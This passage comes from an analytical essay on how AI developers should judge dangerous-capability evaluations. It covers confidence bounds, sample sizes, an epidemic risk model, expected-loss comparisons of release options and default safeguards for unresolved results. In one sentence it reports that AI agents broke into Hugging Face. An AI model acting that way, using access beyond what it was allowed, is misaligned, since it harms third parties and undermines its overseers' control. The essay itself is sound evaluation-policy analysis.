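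This explanation fits Mythos 5 less well, because Anthropic found the judgement difficult. The burden of the required measures may also have played a part. Anthropic could apply the ASL-3 protections by itself, at what it later called a reasonable cost, and OpenAI had safeguards that it could switch on. At higher thresholds, the recommended protections are much harder to achieve. If a model crossed the automated-research threshold, Anthropic would also have to seek outside review of any heavily redacted Risk Report on it. If the company were also clearly ahead of its competitors, it would have to delay development as needed until it could make a strong argument that it had contained the risk of catastrophe.

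Neither company gives cost as a reason for a negative verdict, and there are too few decisions to separate its influence from that of the evidence. But Anthropic's response to Mythos 5 fits the explanation that cost played a part. Anthropic applied what safeguards it could to the public product, and did not declare that the model had crossed a threshold for which it could not promise the recommended security.

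Earlier verdicts also strongly influenced later ones. Once a developer had treated one model as dangerous, it treated later, stronger models the same way, which is sensible because they were unlikely to have lost the capability. Negative verdicts carried over too. Anthropic reasoned that Mythos 5.1 did not reach CB-2 because it had made only modest gains over Mythos 5 and had not overcome the weaknesses that kept that model below the threshold. This inference is much less secure, because a small gain can take a model across a threshold if the previous model was already close.

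Anthropic has described a result that pointed towards danger as "inconclusive". In a test of automated influence campaigns, a version of Mythos 5.1 without safety training scored within the range that Anthropic associates with its Tier 2 threshold for harmful manipulation. The company reasonably doubted the result because the test appeared to have become too easy and used simulated people as targets. Anthropic also had doubts about the model snapshot that its biology experts had tested, but in that case it kept the verdict "does not cross".

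## What "insufficient evidence" should mean for release

Evaluators can use a simple rule to choose between the three verdicts. They set a limit on the true pass rate in each category, run the test, and calculate one-sided 95% lower and upper bounds from the results. They rule the capability in if the lower bound is above the limit and rule it out if the upper bound is below it. Otherwise, the verdict is insufficient evidence. Under this rule, the chance of wrongly ruling a capability in is at most 5%, as is the chance of wrongly ruling it out.

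Gekker and colleagues want experts to agree on such limits while they are designing an evaluation, because disagreements do much more damage at the final assessment.

### The same score at three sizes

In the browser example, a true pass rate of 20% was harmless and 50% was dangerous. Suppose evaluators set the limit at 30%. The table applies the rule to independent tasks with one attempt each.

| Share solved | 6 tasks | 30 tasks | 100 tasks |
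|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% to 39%: insufficient evidence | 0% to 9.5%: ruled out | 0% to 3%: ruled out |
| About one in six | 1 solved, 0.9% to 58%: insufficient evidence | 5 solved, 7% to 32%: insufficient evidence | 17 solved, 11% to 24%: ruled out |
| Half | 3 solved, 15% to 85%: insufficient evidence | 15 solved, 34% to 66%: ruled in | 50 solved, 41% to 59%: ruled in |

With six tasks, no score can rule out the capability at this limit, and only five or six successes can rule it in. Model B's five successes therefore rule the capability in, while Model A's one success leaves it unresolved.

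More tasks help less when the true rate is close to the limit. To have an 80% chance of showing that a model with a true rate of 20% is below the limit, evaluators need about 120 tasks. For a model at 25%, they need about 500. Some categories will stay unresolved at any practical sample size.

The rule also needs a check on the quality of the evidence. *AgentS4D* (2026), a benchmark of risky behaviour by AI agents, has one. It counts a run as unsafe if the run meets any predefined unsafe condition. A run that meets none counts as safe only if the records are good enough to support that verdict, and is otherwise inconclusive. Capability evaluators could do the same. If the model's tools were broken or the model refused to try, 100 failures are insufficient evidence, even though the upper bound is 3%.

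Barnett and Thiergart would object to any use of "ruled out", because better elicitation might always reveal more. But they accept that for misuse, evaluators only have to draw out as much capability as an attacker could. Evaluators can have an advantage, such as access to a version without safety training, although they lose it if someone steals or publishes the model's weights. "Ruled out" is therefore a reasonable verdict if the developer says which attackers it covers and withdraws it when elicitation improves.

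### Where the limit comes from

The 30% limit was an assumption. A real one should depend on how much harm a given pass rate would lead to, which requires a model of the threat. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report for the research organisation GovAI, built one for a single threat: individuals or groups of up to five people who engineer a virus and cause an epidemic. It estimates the annual risk as:

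people × share able to make a virus × share not caught or stopped × share who try in a given year × chance that an attack becomes an epidemic

Righetti adds this up over three groups: biologists with PhDs and laboratory experience, people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering, and everyone else. Righetti uses a sixth number, the deaths in an epidemic, to convert the risk into expected deaths.

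In the main scenario, a trial finds that AI raises the share of science graduates who can make an influenza virus from 1% to 11%. The AI also helps them write attack plans that expert judges consider satisfactory. Righetti assumes that such a model would also help the other two groups, and that more people would try if they expected to succeed. The annual risk of an epidemic then rises from 0.15% to about 1.0%, and expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. The increase amounts to about $100 billion a year at the value US agencies put on a life.

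An increase of about 0.9 percentage points in annual risk for ten points of uplift works out to about 0.09 per point. A government willing to tolerate an extra annual risk of 0.1 percentage points, or roughly 1,300 expected deaths, would therefore set the limit at a rise of about 1.1 points in the share of graduates who succeed.

That limit is very uncertain. Righetti's range for the increase in risk runs from 0.1 to 10 percentage points, so the tolerable rise could be anywhere from 10 points down to 0.1. Six subject experts and five experienced forecasters reviewed the model and gave somewhat lower median estimates, with the risk rising from 0.1% to 0.6%. The evidence is weakest on how many people would try. The calculation also assumes that risk rises linearly with uplift, although Righetti finds that ability and willingness multiply each other's effects.

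The limit is also hard to test. By the earlier formula for comparing two rates, a trial needs about 85 people per arm to detect a rise from 1% to 11%, but about 2,300 to detect a rise from 1% to 2%.

For an automated test, evaluators also need to know how the model's pass rate relates to the success of the people it helps. Nobody has measured this well, since it would take uplift trials and automated tests on the same series of models. Most limits on pass rates will therefore rest on judgement for now. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, gives an example of how to state such a judgement. In the example, science undergraduates score 60% on a laboratory troubleshooting test. A model that scores below 60% probably lacks expert-level skill, because the test is easier than the real work. For the same reason, a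 score above 60% is only weak evidence of danger and calls for more testing. The developer should state beforehand that a test like this can only rule a capability out.

### Comparing the options

After a verdict of insufficient evidence, a developer still has to decide what to do next. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists decisions that evaluation results can guide, including adding technical safeguards, restricting access, delaying release and investigating further. A developer can compare these options by their expected loss, which is the sum of each possible loss multiplied by its probability.

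After one success in six, Model A had a 19% chance of being dangerous, assuming even odds beforehand and a true success rate of either 20% (harmless) or 50% (dangerous). Suppose that releasing a dangerous model without protection is as bad as delaying a harmless one for 100 weeks, so that every loss can be measured in weeks of delay. Safeguards prevent 80% of the harm but make the model less useful, a loss equivalent to five weeks of delay. Restricting the model to vetted users prevents 95% of the harm, with a loss equivalent to 12 weeks.

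| Option | Loss if harmless | Loss if dangerous | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 0 | 100 | 19.3 |
| Release with safeguards | 5 | 25 | 8.9 |
| Restrict to vetted users | 12 | 17 | 13.0 |
| Delay two weeks to add 30 tasks, then choose | 2.4 | 21.4 | 6.0 |
| Release with safeguards, add 30 tasks in two weeks, then choose again | 0.5 | 19.6 | 4.2 |

Among the first three options, plain release is best if the chance of danger is below about 6%, safeguards are best between 6% and 47%, and restricted access is best above that. If release and delay were the only options, as they are for the regulator in Kaur's example, the developer could release the model only if the chance of danger was below about 1%. Safeguards and restricted access let a developer act on a moderate risk without withholding the model from everyone.

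These losses are invented, and real ones are hard to find. OpenAI has published some of its losses from last August, when it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra and was also responding to its agents' break-in at Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and kept its largest planned training run on hold. Monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered, and many of Astra's training and evaluation jobs had to wait for more secure systems. Even a provisional verdict can therefore delay development and raise computing costs, so quick tests that resolve it are valuable.

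### What 30 more tasks are worth

More testing is only worth paying for if it could change the decision. Suppose Model A's evaluators add 30 browser tasks and update the 19% chance of danger. Given the losses above, they would choose as follows:

- If the model solves nine or fewer of the new tasks, release it.
- If it solves 10 or 11, release it with safeguards.
- If it solves 12 or more, restrict it to vetted users.

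Of the 30 tasks, a harmless model would solve nine or fewer 94% of the time, and a dangerous one would solve 12 or more 90% of the time. Averaged over all possible results, the expected loss after the test is 4.0 weeks. Without the test, the best choice is to release the model with safeguards, which has an expected loss of 8.9 weeks. The value of the information is the difference, 4.8 weeks. Perfect knowledge would be worth 5.6 weeks, so these 30 tasks provide most of the value any test could.

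At two working days per task, six specialists could write the tasks in two weeks. The developer would then do better to delay than to release with safeguards and never test. One specialist would need 12 weeks, and the information would not justify that long a delay.

The option in the last row of the table avoids most of this loss. The developer releases the model with safeguards, tests it while they are in place, and then relaxes or tightens them. If the losses in the table build up evenly over a year, two weeks of testing behind safeguards adds little, and the expected loss is 4.2 weeks. If testing takes 12 weeks, the expected loss is still only 5.1 weeks.

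For Model B, the same 30 tasks would be worth about half a day. After five successes in six, the chance that it is dangerous is 98%, so the developer should restrict access, and few plausible results would change that decision. Developers should therefore spend their testing budget on the categories where the decision is close, which may not be the ones with the fewest tasks.

Model A's category could easily stay unresolved after the extra tasks. To rule the capability out, the model would have to solve no more than five of the 36 tasks, and so no more than four of the new ones. A model with a true rate of 20% would do that only 26% of the time. The loss calculation reaches a decision sooner because it assumes the true rate is either 20% or 50%, leaving out rates such as 35%. It also requires less certainty because it takes into account how bad each mistake would be. The verdict records what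 the evidence has established, and when that verdict is "insufficient evidence", the developer still has to choose the safest worthwhile action.

### What to do by default

Few developers will calculate expected losses for every category, and those that do will disagree about the numbers. Developers therefore need a default for unresolved categories.

#### Unresolved means dangerous

The strictest default is to treat the model as dangerous in an unresolved category until the developer shows otherwise. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) cites Miotti and Wasil, who would require developers to provide "affirmative evidence of safety", as companies in other high-risk sectors commonly do. It contrasts them with Righetti, who assumes that policymakers will have to prove that a model is dangerous. The strict default gives developers a strong reason to test properly, because a smaller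 test can never make it easier to clear a model.

The main weakness of treating unresolved categories as dangerous by default is that, with enough categories, at least one will almost always be unresolved. Suppose a model's true pass rate is 10% in each of ten categories, and evaluators use 30 items per category to test whether the rate is below a 30% limit. They would be able to show this for any given category 82% of the time, but at least one of the ten would be unresolved 85% of the time. With six items per category, all ten would be unresolved even if the model failed every item. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes current tests as generally not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability. If that is right, this default would treat every strong model as dangerous in every category.

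Restricting a model because the evidence is insufficient would also limit legitimate users. When OpenAI released Astra as GPT-6 Astra, it limited the model to defensive work such as secure code review and blocked it from creating exploits, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. Trusted users were to get access to more complex work later. Such limits are easier to justify for Astra, which had demonstrably reached the Critical threshold, than for a model that solved one task in six.

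Developers can't easily reduce this drawback by vetting people. Slashdot's *Anthropic Says It Blocked Possible Efforts to Build Biological Weapons* (2026) describes several cases in which Anthropic stopped scientists whose work with Claude could have helped weapons development. Anthropic could not tell whether the research was legitimate. A developer that can't tell after investigating particular users will probably turn away some honest researchers when it screens thousands.

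#### Unresolved is no reason to act

The opposite default is to add safeguards only once evaluators have confirmed a capability. This spares users from restrictions based on a few lucky successes, and most unresolved categories may well be harmless. But it treats inconclusive results as evidence of safety. For Model A, it means releasing without safeguards, which has more than twice the expected loss of releasing with them.

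Allowing release without safeguards when evidence is insufficient also rewards developers for testing less. A dangerous model with a true success rate of 50% has a 71% chance of being ruled in by a 30-item test, but only an 11% chance with a six-item test. A developer of such a model who cut the test from 30 items to six would save money and usually avoid the safeguards.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) makes a similar argument about regulation. It warns that a very high standard of evidence can lead governments to systematically neglect certain risks, and that defenders of tobacco and fossil fuels used demands for evidence to delay action. It argues that regulators should first make sure that somebody gathers the evidence. A default that lets developers avoid action when evidence is missing gives them a reason not to gather it.

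#### Match the safeguards to the upper bound, and set a date

The third default is to release the model with safeguards suited to the highest pass rate consistent with the data, and to set a deadline for further testing. Model A's upper bound is 58%, so for now it would get the browser safeguards meant for a dangerous model. If it then solved six of the 30 new tasks, its upper bound would fall to about a third, just above the limit, and monitoring might be enough.

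Anthropic's 2025 policy had some of this structure. While upgrading a model's safeguards, Anthropic would run a follow-up assessment to confirm that the model didn't need stronger ones. But a developer also needs a deadline for finding out whether weaker safeguards would be enough. Without one, precautions will become permanent by default, as they largely have in biology.

This option is the best of the three for models that a developer hosts on its own computers. Developers still have a reason to test, because testing a harmless model on more items usually lowers its upper bound and so reduces its safeguards. The option also limits the burden on researchers, since the safeguards cover one category and come up for review. Righetti reaches a similar conclusion about the epidemic scenario and compares targeted safeguards to seatbelts, which made cars safer without a ban.

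Requiring safeguards wherever evidence is insufficient doesn't fully answer the objection about small categories. A six-item category with no successes still has an upper bound of 39% on its success rate, so a developer with many such categories would need safeguards in all of them. But the model could still be released, and the developer could reduce the number of categories that need safeguards by testing the most harmful ones first.

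Developers could also exploit it, in at least three ways:

- They could leave a dangerous category out of the evaluation. A category that appears in the threat model but has no items should therefore count as unresolved, with an upper bound of 100%.
- They could merge a small category into a large, harmless one, so that its successes disappear into the average. Fixing the categories before testing, preferably with an outside expert, would prevent this.
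- They could let the date pass. The developer should commit in advance to a stricter measure if that happens, such as restricting the category to vetted users.

#### Evidence from outside the test

Sometimes other evidence should count for more than the interval. Suppose earlier models and expert reviews had put the chance that Model A is dangerous at 10% rather than 50%. Its one success in six would then reduce that chance to 2.6%, and releasing it without safeguards would have a lower expected loss than releasing it with them. Developers should be able to use such evidence, but they should publish the starting estimate before the test, because they could justify almost any decision by choosing the estimate afterwards.

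Competitors' releases are a different kind of evidence. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. If attackers can already use an equally capable model, one more release may add little harm. That is a reason to change the estimated loss, but not the verdict on the model. Anthropic's current policy partly separates the two. Anthropic promises to acknowledge significant absolute risks even when its own contribution is small. If a comparison with competitors plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, Anthropic's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, must both approve the Risk Report.

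Reversibility matters even more, because a developer can add safeguards to a hosted model later but can't recall weights that people have downloaded. McCaslin and colleagues note that decisions to release open weights are often irreversible. Attackers can also remove many of the safeguards and fine-tune the model themselves, which takes away the evaluators' advantage. Developers then can't rely on releasing now and testing in the meantime. For open-weight models, they should therefore use the strict default in categories that could cause mass harm, and resolve those categories before release.

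### A template for each category

Outsiders can check a developer's verdicts only if they have the counts. Kaur reviewed nine public documents from frontier developers and found only one result reported with exact numbers of both harmful outcomes and trials. None of the documents gave the correlation between trials.

Kaur's template has 22 fields for each category, and STREAM has 28 criteria, most of which apply to a whole evaluation. Both are useful for a full technical report. A shorter template would fit into a system card once for every category. The developer could give an outside body any details too sensitive to publish, as STREAM recommends. The right-hand column shows the shorter template filled in for Model A.

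| Field | What to report | Model A, browser escapes |
|---|---|---|
| Items | Number of distinct items, and how many authors or programs they come from | 6 tasks by three authors |
| Attempts | Attempts at each item | 1 |
| Successes | Number of items solved, and successes on each if there were several attempts | 1 task |
| Interval | One-sided 95% lower and upper bounds, widened if the items are related | 0.9% to 58% |
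| Smallest detectable rate | Lowest true pass rate that would give a 95% chance of at least one success | 39% |
| Limit | The highest tolerable pass rate, the reason for it, and the date it was set | 30%, between the harmless and dangerous levels; set before testing |
| Verdict | Ruled in, ruled out or insufficient evidence | Insufficient evidence |
| What would change it | Results that would lead to a different verdict | Of 30 new tasks, four or fewer solved would rule it out and 15 or more would rule it in |
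| Until then | Safeguards in place, the date of the next test, and what happens if the developer misses it | Exploit requests blocked; new tasks finished in two weeks, or vetted users only |
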